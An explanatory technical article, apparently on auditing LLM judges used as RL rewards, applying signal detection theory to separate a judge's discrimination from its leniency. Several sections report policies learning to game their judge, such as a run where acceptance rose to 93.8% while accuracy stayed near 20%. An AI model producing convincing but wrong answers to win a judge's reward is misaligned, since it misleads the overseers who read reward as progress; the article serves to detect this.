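# Separating discrimination from response bias when a model judge's yes-probability is the reward

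## How a judge's yes-probability becomes a reward, and the two things it mixes

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by scoring its responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward exactly by comparing a final number with an answer key or running code against tests. Most tasks have no such program, so developers often use a second language model, called the judge, to classify each response as acceptable or not. The judge's weights normally stay fixed while the policy's weights change.

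A judge's score depends on how well the judge tells good responses from bad ones (its discrimination) and on how ready it is to say yes (its criterion, or response bias). A judge can discriminate well and still say yes too readily or too reluctantly. Psychologists met the same problem in human observers decades ago, and they use signal detection theory to measure the two separately.

### From two token probabilities to a number

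*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) trained a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition maths problems. One of the judges was a 27-billion-parameter model. For each response, its prompt contained the problem, the response and the question "Is the assistant's final answer to this math problem correct?", with two options, correct and incorrect. The prompt did not include the reference answer, and the judge wrote no critique. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the training code read the probabilities of the two tokens that stood for the options.

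Suppose the judge gives 0.60 to "yes" and 0.15 to "no", and scatters the other 0.25 over tokens that answer nothing. Rescaling the two so that they sum to one gives the yes-probability:

p = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)] = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) gives the same formula for a judge that answers 1 or 0, and its experiment used the logarithm of p as the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor used p itself, after averaging over both orders of the options and applying a two-parameter correction they had fitted on labelled responses.

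The same two token probabilities also give the verdict logit, the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no). In the example it is ln 4, or about 1.39. The logit is zero when the judge is evenly split, 2.2 at a yes-probability of 0.90 and 4.6 at 0.99. The step from 0.90 to 0.99 is therefore slightly longer on the logit scale than the step from 0.50 to 0.90, which makes small differences in probability between confident verdicts easier to see. A hard verdict discards this detail and records 1 if the logit is above zero and 0 otherwise. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines both hard and soft rewards, though its judge sees a reference answer. The choice between hard and soft rewards changes how a lenient judge affects training.

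A judge's yes-probability was used as a score before it was used as a reward. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) asked a model "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the likelihood of "Yes" as a score to re-rank finished solutions. The practice also extends beyond maths. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) trains chat models using a judge's probability that a response is safe as the reward.

### One step of GRPO

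Both maths experiments feed the score into GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO as a variant of an older algorithm, PPO, that removes the critic, a separately trained model that predicts the expected reward. GRPO instead uses the average score of a few responses to the same prompt.

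In one step the policy writes several responses to a prompt and the judge scores each. The training code subtracts the group's mean from every score; what remains is the response's advantage. Some versions then divide by the group's standard deviation. Finally an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Here is an invented group of four, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.29:

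| Response | In fact | Yes-probability | Minus the mean | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.95 | +0.30 | +1.04 |
| B | correct | 0.60 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| C | wrong | 0.85 | +0.20 | +0.69 |
| D | wrong | 0.20 | −0.45 | −1.55 |

The update makes C more likely and B slightly less likely, although B is right and C is wrong. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran 100 such steps with 32 prompts and 8 responses per prompt, and did not divide. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* used groups of four and did divide. If every response in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

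Response C is an accepted error, a wrong response that the judge accepts. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) gives a real example, a solution in which every step is right until the last sum, where 5 + 8 + 28 is given as 31 instead of 41. The strong judge in that experiment accepted it.

A judge might give C a score of 0.85 because it cannot distinguish this kind of mistake from sound work, or because it would give about 0.85 to nearly any tidy solution. These two problems have different remedies, and we can't tell from a single score which remedy to apply.

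### Signal detection theory

Engineers in the 1940s and early 1950s worked out much of the mathematics for deciding whether a blip on a noisy radar screen is an aircraft. In 1954 the psychologists Wilson Tanner and John Swets applied it to human vision. Psychophysics is the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli, and in 1966 David Green and Swets published *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, in which they criticised the field's older methods for confusing how well a person could detect a signal with how willing the person was to report one. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Wixted (2026) traces the underlying idea to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 treated a sensation as a noisy measurement, so that someone lifting two weights will sometimes feel the lighter one as heavier.

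Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* illustrates the standard model with an observer on a foggy night who is trying to tell whether somebody is coming down the street. The observer combines footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume into one number, the strength of the evidence. That number varies from occasion to occasion and is higher on average when somebody is there. But its distributions with and without somebody there overlap, so no rule avoids every error. The observer sets a threshold and says yes whenever the evidence exceeds it.

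For a judge, the verdict logit can serve as the evidence. The logits of correct responses form one distribution, and those of wrong responses form another, which sits lower and overlaps the first. The hard verdict puts the threshold at zero. In Fechner's experiments, a person lifting the same weight twice feels it differently each time, whereas a judge with fixed parameters returns practically the same logit for the same question and response. The spread in a judge's evidence therefore comes almost entirely from the responses, because some correct solutions look poor and some wrong ones look excellent.

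Every verdict falls into one of four cells:

| | Judge says yes | Judge says no |
|---|---|---|
| Response is correct | hit | miss |
| Response is wrong | false alarm (accepted error) | correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of correct responses that the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The misses and correct rejections are what is left over in each row, so H and F carry all the information. Three measures follow from them:

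d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

J = H − F

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.98) is about 2.05.

The judge's threshold affects c but not d′. If the evidence has mean μ₁ for correct responses and μ₀ for wrong ones, with the same standard deviation σ for both, and the threshold is t, then z(H) = (μ₁ − t)/σ and z(F) = (μ₀ − t)/σ. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels t and gives d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ, the distance between the means in standard deviations. Averaging them and changing the sign gives c = (t − m)/σ, where m is the midpoint between the means. So c is negative when the threshold is below the midpoint, which makes the judge lenient, and positive when it is above, which makes the judge strict.

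Wixted illustrates this with two imaginary people in a memory test, and their figures serve equally well for two judges who each read as many correct responses as wrong ones:

| | H | F | Verdicts right | J | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.84 | 0.16 | 84% | 0.68 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Lenient | 0.98 | 0.50 | 74% | 0.48 | 2.05 | −1.03 |

The two judges separate correct from wrong responses equally well, but the lenient judge's threshold is a full standard deviation too low. Someone comparing them by their share of right verdicts would choose the balanced judge and wrongly conclude that the lenient one is worse at spotting errors. Raising the lenient judge's threshold would not reduce its discrimination.

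J, usually called Youden's J, misleads in the same way, since it drops from 0.68 to 0.48 with no loss of discrimination. It is still useful because, with hard verdicts as the reward, it equals the average reward for correct responses minus the average reward for wrong ones. But J describes a judge at only one threshold, and some papers, including Zhou's below, call it "discrimination".

The signs and zero points of these measures also differ between papers, so they need checking. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which applies the theory to 14 judges, counts accepting a correct answer as the hit, and its c agrees with the one above. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) counts rejecting an error as the hit, which leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so its lenient overseers have positive values. Landy measures c from the middle of the noise distribution,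 which makes it larger by half of d′. Wixted's text treats a lenient criterion as negative, but his printed formula lacks the minus sign and gives the opposite sign.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from very strict to very lenient. A judge so strict that it accepts nothing is at the bottom left, and one so lenient that it accepts everything is at the top right. Discrimination determines how far the curve bows towards the top left corner, and the criterion determines where along the curve the judge operates. To get more than one point on the curve from human observers, experimenters have to change the payoffs or ask for confidence ratings. A judge that returns a probability gives every response a graded score, so one pass over a labelled set is enough to plot the whole curve.

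Landy derives that the area under the ROC curve, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means ranking at chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. In the model with two normal curves of equal width, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76 and a d′ of 2 to 0.92. The AUC does not require that model, and Wixted recommends it for applied work because real ROC curves often depart from the model's symmetry. Adding the same amount to every verdict logit leaves the AUC unchanged, no matter how many more responses end up above zero.

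### What accuracy and average reward leave open

Another defect of the share of right verdicts, besides the one in the table, is that it depends on the base rate, the share of responses that are correct. If only 20% of responses are correct, a judge that rejects everything is right 80% of the time with no discrimination.

Average reward is worse placed still, because computing it involves no labels at all. With hard verdicts it equals the share of responses that the judge accepts. Writing π for the base rate,

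average reward = πH + (1 − π)F

The equation has one observed number and three unknowns. If a policy is right 40% of the time and the judge has H = 0.90 and F = 0.30, the average reward is 0.54. If training lifts the policy to 60% correct and nothing else changes, the reward rises to 0.66. The reward also rises to 0.66 if the policy stays at 40% but its wrong answers become plausible enough to push F to 0.50. The training curves would look the same. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the limiting case of a judge that calls every response correct, which produces a perfect score whatever the true accuracy. When the yes-probability is the reward, the average scores of correct and wrong responses replace H and F, and the equation still has three unknowns.

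The reward can rise because the answers improve or because the policy gets the judge to say yes more easily, and both happen. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, training on the plain token-probability judge raised the policy's accuracy on 500 held-out problems from 72.2% to 75.5%. Training on their main judge, which takes the same kind of question but uses a specially trained output layer, raised it to 76.8%. Training on the answer key itself gave 76.9%, and random rewards gave 72.8%. Over all 100 steps, the main judge's average reward stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy. The experiment used one small policy and one training run per judge, but the gain over random rewards is well outside the noise.

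Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the opposite. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its own answers without a reference, and then trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers using DPO, which learns from such pairs directly, rather than GRPO. Acceptance rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The set-up was vulnerable from the start. By the equation above, correct answers supplied about 20 of the initial 71.6 points of acceptance, and wrong answers supplied more than 51.

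Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only 0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.74 without it. This is expected, since a policy with few wrong answers gives the judge few to accept. A control run changed only the reward, to exact match with the true answer. Accuracy rose by three points and the judge's acceptance did not outpace it, which ties the inflation to the judge.

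### A frozen judge and a moving criterion

A judge's measured criterion can change even when the judge is frozen. The same response to the same question gets the same logit throughout training, and the threshold stays at zero. But H and F, and therefore d′ and c, depend on the set of responses being judged, and the policy changes that set at every step. When Zhou used the frozen, untrained model to judge wrong answers, its false-alarm rate was 0.65 on answers from before training and 0.89 on answers from after.

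In the formula c = (t − m)/σ, training cannot change t, but it can move m, the midpoint between the humps. If the policy learns a habit that adds the same offset to the logit of every response, right or wrong, both humps move towards yes, so d′ stays the same and c falls by the full amount. If only the wrong answers become more plausible, their hump moves towards the other one, d′ falls by the distance moved and c falls by half of it. If the policy gives correct answers more often, but the logits for right and wrong answers are each distributed as before, neither d′ nor c changes, and the rise in reward reflects a real improvement in the answers.

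Zhou's figures for outside judges allow a rough calculation of d′ and c. Several models that took no part in the training re-scored the policy's answers from before and after it, and adding the published J values to the false-alarm rates gives the hit rates. For Qwen3-8B, H goes from 0.945 to 0.935 and F from 0.585 to 0.833. In the equal-variance model, d′ falls from 1.38 to 0.55 and c from −0.91 to −1.24. Almost all of the change is in the wrong answers, which moved about three quarters of a standard deviation towards yes. By these measures, although its weights had not changed, the judge was more lenient on the later answers and worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

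The judge was far too lenient to begin with. How strict a judge should be depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. Landy gives the best criterion for an observer who knows both. When 21% of answers are correct and d′ is 1.38, the criterion that minimizes errors is c = +0.96. The judge's criterion was almost two standard deviations more lenient than that. It had read the answers one at a time, with no information about how few were correct.

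Llama-3.1-8B, a judge from a different family, reacted differently to the same answers. Its false-alarm rate also rose, from 0.48 to 0.57, but its hit rate fell from 0.75 to 0.65. As a result, d′ fell from 0.72 to 0.21, while the criterion c barely moved, from −0.31 to −0.28. Llama had lost most of its ability to tell the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. The false-alarm rate alone can't distinguish this loss from greater leniency, since it rose for both judges.

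## Measuring discrimination and criterion on labelled responses

Distinguishing leniency from poor discrimination requires responses whose correctness is known. An auditor samples the policy's responses, obtains a trusted label for each that does not depend on the judge, and compares the labels with the judge's verdict logits. A few hundred labels give a usable estimate of d′ and c at one point in training. But GRPO depends on how the judge ranks responses to the same prompt, and estimating that takes more prompts.

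### Drawing and labelling the responses

The sample should come from the policy in training, with its current weights, training prompts and training temperature. A judge's d′ depends on the responses it scores, as Qwen3-8B's drop on Zhou's later answers showed. Answers that other models wrote for a public benchmark may give a quite different d′, and an audit goes out of date as the policy changes. GRPO already samples a group of responses per prompt, so it is simplest to set aside whole groups from a training step.

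The labels can come from an answer key, a test suite or a person. A second language model is a weaker choice because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) cites a panel of nine judges whose votes carried about as much information as those of two independent judges.

Grading against an answer key still requires a program to decide whether two answers match, and simple programs reject many correct answers because of their formatting. Xin compared the verdicts of several such programs with human labels on 5,556 maths answers, a sample that deliberately included disputed cases. Exact string matching agreed with the human label 76% of the time, and a looser string match agreed 90% of the time. A numeric parser reached 98% agreement but could handle only 31% of the answers.

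Such errors distort both measures. Suppose that half the responses are correct and that the labels mark 30% of those as wrong. A judge with H = 0.757 and F = 0.243 has a true d′ of 1.39 and a criterion of zero. The judge accepts most of the mislabelled correct answers, and these count as false alarms, so F appears to be 0.36. The measured d′ would be 1.05 and the measured c −0.17, making a neutral judge look less discriminating and slightly lenient. A quick way to check for this is to read by hand a few dozen of the "wrong" responses that the judge accepted.

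If one class is rare, the auditor can label extra responses from it, because H uses only correct responses and F only wrong ones. But the choice of what to label must not depend on the judge's verdict unless the auditor corrects for it. Labelling only accepted responses shows what share of them are wrong, but it gives neither H nor F, because the sample has no misses or correct rejections. An auditor who wants more accepted responses, since those earn the reward, can label accepted and rejected ones at different known rates and weight each count by the inverse of its rate.

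For each response, the auditor then records the prompt, the label and the verdict logit. The auditor should give the judge exactly the prompt used in training, with the options in the same order, because changing the wording or order can shift the logit.

### From counts to d′ and c

A hypothetical audit covers 50 prompts with 8 responses each, 400 in all. The labels mark 240 responses as correct and 160 as wrong. The judge accepts 228 of the correct responses and 96 of the wrong ones, so the raw hit rate is H = 0.95 and the raw false-alarm rate is F = 0.60.

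Before converting these to z values, it is best to apply the log-linear correction, which adds half a response to each of the four cells:

H = (hits + 0.5) / (correct responses + 1) = 228.5 / 241 = 0.948

F = (false alarms + 0.5) / (wrong responses + 1) = 96.5 / 161 = 0.599

The correction changes d′ from 1.39 to 1.38 and c from −0.95 to −0.94, a negligible difference at this sample size. It matters much more when a judge accepts every correct response in the sample, because z(1) is infinite and d′ has no finite value without the correction. With 40 correct responses, all accepted, the correction gives H = 40.5/41 and z(H) = 2.25.

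The older 1/(2N) rule changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N) respectively, where N is the number of responses used to compute the rate. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared this rule with the log-linear correction in simulations where the observer's true d′ was known. The log-linear estimates were usually closer to the true d′ and were always too low on average, whereas the 1/(2N) estimates could be too high or too low on average.

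Neither rule reliably corrects estimates of d′ when the sample is small and the observer is very lenient. In simulations with a true d′ of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0.95, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average estimate of 0.56 from 100 trials and 0.95 from 400. This bias grew quickly as the simulated observers became more lenient, so a small audit could make a judge that accepts nearly everything appear unable to discriminate.

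How many labels are enough depends on the rates as well as the totals. Slides by Tan and Pizlo start from the binomial variance of each rate, H(1 − H)/N for the hit rate, and carry it over to z with a local straight-line approximation. The variance of z(H) is then H(1 − H)/(Nφ²), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z(H). Adding the matching term for F gives the variance of d′, and the standard error of c is half that of d′. For a judge with H = 0.95 and F = 0.60 the formula gives:

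| Correct responses | Wrong responses | Standard error of d′ | Standard error of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 240 | 160 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 360 | 40 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so even 400 labels leave d′ uncertain by a third of a unit. The source of this uncertainty is easier to see in the version of the theory described by Kornbrot (2005) in *Signal Detection Theory, the Approach of Choice*. It replaces z(p) with the logit, ln[p/(1 − p)], and Kornbrot measures discrimination as half the difference between two logits. The standard error of the unhalved difference is the square root of 1/hits + 1/misses + 1/false alarms + 1/correct rejections. In the invented audit, the 12 misses account for almost three quarters of the variance. The smallest of these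 four counts limits the precision, and for a lenient judge that is usually the misses.

All these formulas assume independent responses, but responses to the same prompt are not independent. Xin measured how strongly a checking program's errors clustered within 24,998 groups of eight responses from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and found a correlation ρ of 0.53. The survey-sampling formula for clustered data divides the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ for groups of k. Here the divisor is 4.7, so eight responses carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. If a judge's errors clustered as strongly, the standard error of 0.17 for the invented audit would roughly double. The correlation for a language-model judge could be quite different, because Xin's checkers were rule-based programs and part of the correlation may reflect differences in prompt difficulty.

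The auditor can bootstrap by prompt without knowing the correlation. From the 50 prompts, the auditor draws 50 at random with replacement, keeps every response belonging to each drawn prompt, and recomputes H, F, d′ and c. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each measure form its interval. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) resamples prompts in this way. To compare two judges, the auditor runs both on the same responses and takes the difference in d′ within each resample, which removes the variation that the judges share.

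For a fixed number of labels, using more prompts with fewer responses each usually gives tighter estimates of d′ and c. But one response per prompt is too few to show how the judge ranks responses to the same prompt.

### Three judges with the same discrimination

The three judges below have the same discrimination (d′ = 1.39, AUC = 0.84) and differ only in their thresholds. The last two columns give the share of right verdicts when 90% of responses are correct and when 17% are.

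| Judge | H | F | c | J | Right verdicts, 90% correct | Right verdicts, 17% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lenient | 0.95 | 0.60 | −0.95 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| B, neutral | 0.757 | 0.243 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| C, strict | 0.40 | 0.05 | +0.95 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

A has the highest accuracy on an easy set of prompts and C has the highest on a hard set, where the ranking is completely reversed. A's 0.90 on the easy set is 0.895 before rounding, slightly lower than the accuracy of accepting every response.

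Youden's J does not depend on the base rate, and B has the highest J both times. But A and C both have a J of 0.35, although A accepts 60% of the wrong responses and C rejects 60% of the correct ones, a difference that only the criterion c shows.

The three could even be one model, since subtracting 0.95 standard deviations from each of A's logits turns A into B, and subtracting the same amount again turns B into C. If A accepts too many errors, replacing it with a larger model might therefore only move the threshold, which could be done at less expense by adjusting A. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a similar case in industry. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion has changed. This finding led to remedies that would fail if the cause were declining sensitivity.

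Landy derives the best criterion as c = ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′, where π is the base rate of correct responses and the two kinds of error count equally. The best criterion is −1.58 when 90% of responses are correct and +1.14 when 17% are. Of the three, A is nearest to it in the first case and C in the second, so the ranking flips. As a policy improves during training, the best criterion becomes more lenient, so a judge's accuracy can rise or fall while its d′ and c stay fixed.

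### Ranking within a prompt

If a judge scores every response to one prompt higher by the same amount, perhaps because the question looks easy, GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group's mean. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) states more generally that adding any function of the prompt alone to a score leaves every comparison between responses to that prompt unchanged. When the shift is in the logit and the reward is the yes-probability, the gaps between scores change somewhat, but the responses stay in the same order.

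A pooled AUC, which compares each correct response with every wrong response in the audit, mixes this irrelevant information with the relevant kind. Here are eight invented logits:

| Prompt | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.0, 2.6, 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Hard | −1.0 | −0.6, −1.4, −2.0 |

There are 16 ways to pair a correct response with a wrong one, and the correct response has the higher logit in 12 of them, so the pooled AUC is 0.75. Only 6 of the pairs share a prompt, and the correct response has the higher logit in 3 of those, which is no better than chance. The other 10 pairs compare responses to different prompts, which GRPO never does. The judge ranks 9 of those 10 correctly, but only because all responses to the easy prompt score high and most of them are right.

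Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the relation as

pooled AUC = λ × within-prompt AUC + (1 − λ) × between-prompt AUC

where λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs that come from the same prompt. In the example λ is 6/16. It shrinks quickly as prompts are added: with 50 prompts of the same size and the same number of correct responses, it is 1/50. A pooled AUC from a real audit is therefore almost entirely a between-prompt figure, and a pooled d′ has the same weakness.

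Bulut shows how large the gap between pooled and within-problem AUC can be, though with a probe rather than a judge. The probe, a simple classifier, used a model's internal state after four tokens of a solution to predict whether the solution would be correct. Its pooled AUC on 128 maths problems was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its average within-problem AUC was 0.496, with a 95% interval from 0.466 to 0.527. The probe had learned which problems were easy but had no measurable ability to distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem.

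A judge can get a high pooled AUC just by recognising easy problems. Bulut scored each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 solutions by the success of the model's other attempts at the same problem, without reading the solution, and got a pooled AUC of 0.873.

Landesberg found a milder version of this with GPT-5 as the judge, scoring four responses to each of 5,000 chat prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 within prompts. Choosing the highest-scored response to each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. Three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt. The reference scores measured general quality rather than correctness, and the four responses came from different models or system prompts,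 so 0.27 is not an estimate for a maths judge in GRPO.

The pooled AUC can also understate how well the judge ranks responses within a group. This happens if the judge's logits shift from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to difficulty, which widens both logit distributions.

To compute the within-prompt AUC, the auditor takes each prompt with at least one correct and one wrong response and counts the correct-wrong pairs in which the correct response has the higher logit, counting ties as half. Dividing the total count by the total number of pairs gives Bulut's within-prompt term. Prompts with an even split of correct and wrong responses contribute the most pairs, so averaging the prompts equally gives a slightly different number. Bulut's figure of 0.496 comes from weighting each problem by its failures, while weighting by pairs gives 0.515. Either weighting works if the audit uses it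 throughout.

The within-prompt AUC excludes prompts whose responses all received the same verdict. In Xin's groups of eight, the checkers gave all eight responses the same verdict about two thirds of the time. At that rate, an auditor who wants 100 usable prompts has to label responses to about 300. The excluded prompts can still affect training, because a graded reward gives different scores to the responses in an all-wrong group, and the policy learns to prefer the highest-scoring wrong answers.

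The formula AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a z value into a proportion, relates within-prompt AUC to d′. Within-prompt AUCs of 0.70 and 0.84 correspond to d′ values of 0.74 and 1.41. For hard verdicts, the criterion can be computed from the hit rate H and false-alarm rate F pooled across prompts, because the threshold is zero for every prompt and the pooled rates correctly describe how often the judge accepts each kind of response.

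Pooled ranking is the right measure for other uses of the same score, such as filtering a dataset, where the highest-scoring responses are kept across all prompts and the prompt-level part of the score therefore matters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without a term that matched each prompt's average score to its average human rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models without the term ordered slightly more pairs correctly within prompts (76.1% against 75.3%), but the dataset they selected was worse by 0.12 points on a scale from 0 to 4. A team that uses one judge for both GRPO and filtering needs to measure both within-prompt and pooled ranking.

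### Unequal spread and crowded probabilities

So far d′ has rested on the assumption that the logits of correct and wrong responses have the same standard deviation. Testing this requires the whole ROC curve rather than a single pair of H and F. The auditor picks perhaps eight thresholds, computes H and F at each, converts them to z values and plots z(H) against z(F) to get the z-ROC. If both logit distributions are normal, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the wrong responses' logits divided by that of the correct ones. A slope of 1 means equal spread. A slope below 1 means that the correct responses' logits vary more, as would happen if the judge gave some correct responses very high logits and others much lower ones.

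When the slope is not 1, d′ depends on the threshold, and it no longer separates discrimination from criterion. Take one judge with a slope of 0.6 and read its curve at two thresholds:

| Threshold | F | H | d′ from that point | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| Strict | 0.05 | 0.56 | 1.80 | 1.39 |

The curve is the same in both rows, with an AUC of 0.84. Yet an auditor using d′ would conclude that the stricter threshold had greatly improved the judge's discrimination. The measure in the last column, d_a, divides the distance between the means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. With s for the slope,

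d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

The bracketed term equals the intercept of the z-ROC line, so it is the same at every threshold. When s is 1, the formula reduces to d′. In the normal model, d_a also equals √2·z(AUC). If the d_a from the fitted line and the d_a from the measured AUC differ widely, the normal model does not describe the data.

Ordinary regression is the wrong way to fit the line because it assumes that the horizontal positions are exact, and here both rates have sampling error. Stanislaw and Todorov show that predicting z(H) from z(F) gives a different line from predicting z(F) from z(H). The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. The points on the curve all come from the same responses, so the interval for the slope should again come from resampling prompts.

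Judges often make this harder by giving nearly every response a probability close to 0 or 1. The logit scale reduces this crowding by mapping 0.999 and 0.9999 to 6.9 and 9.2, but only if the code subtracts the two log-probabilities directly and keeps enough digits. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in model training, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1, and no later transformation can undo the resulting ties.

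Tied scores can hide a judge's ability to discriminate. In Landesberg's experiment, GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, and two thirds of the pairs tied. For tied pairs in which one response was better according to the reference, Landesberg asked the judge to compare the two directly. When the judge chose one, it was correct 78.5% of the time. An audit should therefore report the share of tied pairs beside the AUC.

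If the logits themselves form two tight clumps, equally spaced thresholds leave most intervals almost empty, and the fitted slope and d_a then depend on a few responses. It is safer to place the thresholds at quantiles, so that each interval contains the same number of responses. Where a threshold still gives a rate of exactly 0 or 1, Hautus recommends merging neighbouring intervals rather than correcting the rate, because every correction adds some bias. If the z-ROC is still visibly curved, it is better to drop the normal model and report the AUC. In Kornbrot's reanalysis of four people's visual judgements, area measures gave the most consistent results, and normal and logistic models fitted about equally well.

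Crowding also weakens the link between AUC and reward. A correct response at 0.9999 and a wrong one at 0.998 are in the right order, but their rewards differ by only about 0.002. The average yes-probability of correct responses minus that of wrong ones, computed within prompts, measures how large a reward difference the judge's ranking produces.

### A test on question-answering models

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) applied the unequal-variance analysis to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base, which has had no instruction tuning. Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. The models did not judge anyone's responses. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its own answer, and the paper measured how well this separated correct answers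 from wrong ones.

Cacioli's main preregistered hypothesis was that temperature would act like a change of payoff in a human experiment, shifting the criterion without affecting discrimination. The hypothesis failed because AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures in every combination of model and dataset, while the criterion became less lenient. The higher AUC did not reflect better knowledge. Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy on TriviaQA trivia questions fell from 59% to 34%. A higher temperature makes a model produce different answers, whose log-probabilities are spread further apart.

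This result does not apply to the judge's own temperature. When the responses are fixed, dividing the judge's logits by a temperature changes neither their order nor their signs, so H, F, d′, c and AUC stay the same and only the yes-probabilities become more or less extreme. The policy's temperature can change these measures because it changes the responses in the audit.

The equal-variance assumption also failed. The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, ranging from 0.52 to 0.84, and the slopes for the two instruction-tuned models were further from 1 than those for the base model. At slopes like these, d′ from a single threshold could be about as misleading as in the table above. It is less certain how far below 1 the true ratios lie. Cacioli also estimated the ratio by fitting the full model. On TriviaQA at temperature 1, this gave 0.88 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with a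 slope of 0.63, and 1.17 for the base model, compared with a slope of 0.78. Such gaps suggest that the distributions are not normal. The paper's printed formula for d_a also attaches s to z(H) instead of z(F), which is inconsistent with its definition of s.

Cacioli's best-known comparison concerns calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. On TriviaQA at temperature 1:

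| | Calibration error | d_a | AUC | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.089 | 1.39 | 0.773 | −2.40 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.112 | 1.97 | 0.713 | −2.69 |

Llama ranks first on calibration error, and Mistral ranks first on d_a. Cacioli concludes that Mistral discriminates better and needs only a different criterion. But Llama is also ahead of Mistral on AUC, which measures discrimination without assuming normal curves. In the normal model, Mistral's AUC of 0.713 would correspond to a d_a of 0.80, far from the published 1.97. Mistral's d_a also depends heavily on the binning. Across temperatures, it ranges from 1.68 to 2.15 with bins of equal width and from 1.45 to 1.59 with bins of equal count, while AUC hardly changes. At temperature 0.1, Mistral's criterion is −2.88 with a bootstrap interval of zero width, which suggests that the estimate is stuck at a limit.

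Calibration and discrimination are different properties, so one model can be better calibrated than another but worse at discrimination. This pair of models is poor evidence of that, because whether they show it depends on which of the two measures of discrimination is used, and the AUC is the more reliable one.

The labels were also rough, since a human check of 1,200 of the automatic matches found that 30% of correct answers had been marked wrong, the same rate as in the earlier labelling example. Cacioli argues that this lowers all the d_a values alike, so comparisons still hold. That is plausible across temperatures, but less so between models that phrase their answers differently.

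In a side experiment, Cacioli compared the log-probabilities that a model gave to reference answers with those it gave to wrong answers. d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4 when the wrong answers were randomly chosen, but about zero in most conditions when they were the model's own. The models' own errors were fluent enough to get log-probabilities similar to those of the reference answers. An audit that adds mismatched or artificially corrupted answers to its wrong class could overstate discrimination in the same way, because the policy itself writes the wrong responses that earn reward in training.

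## Testing whether an offset is a shift of criterion

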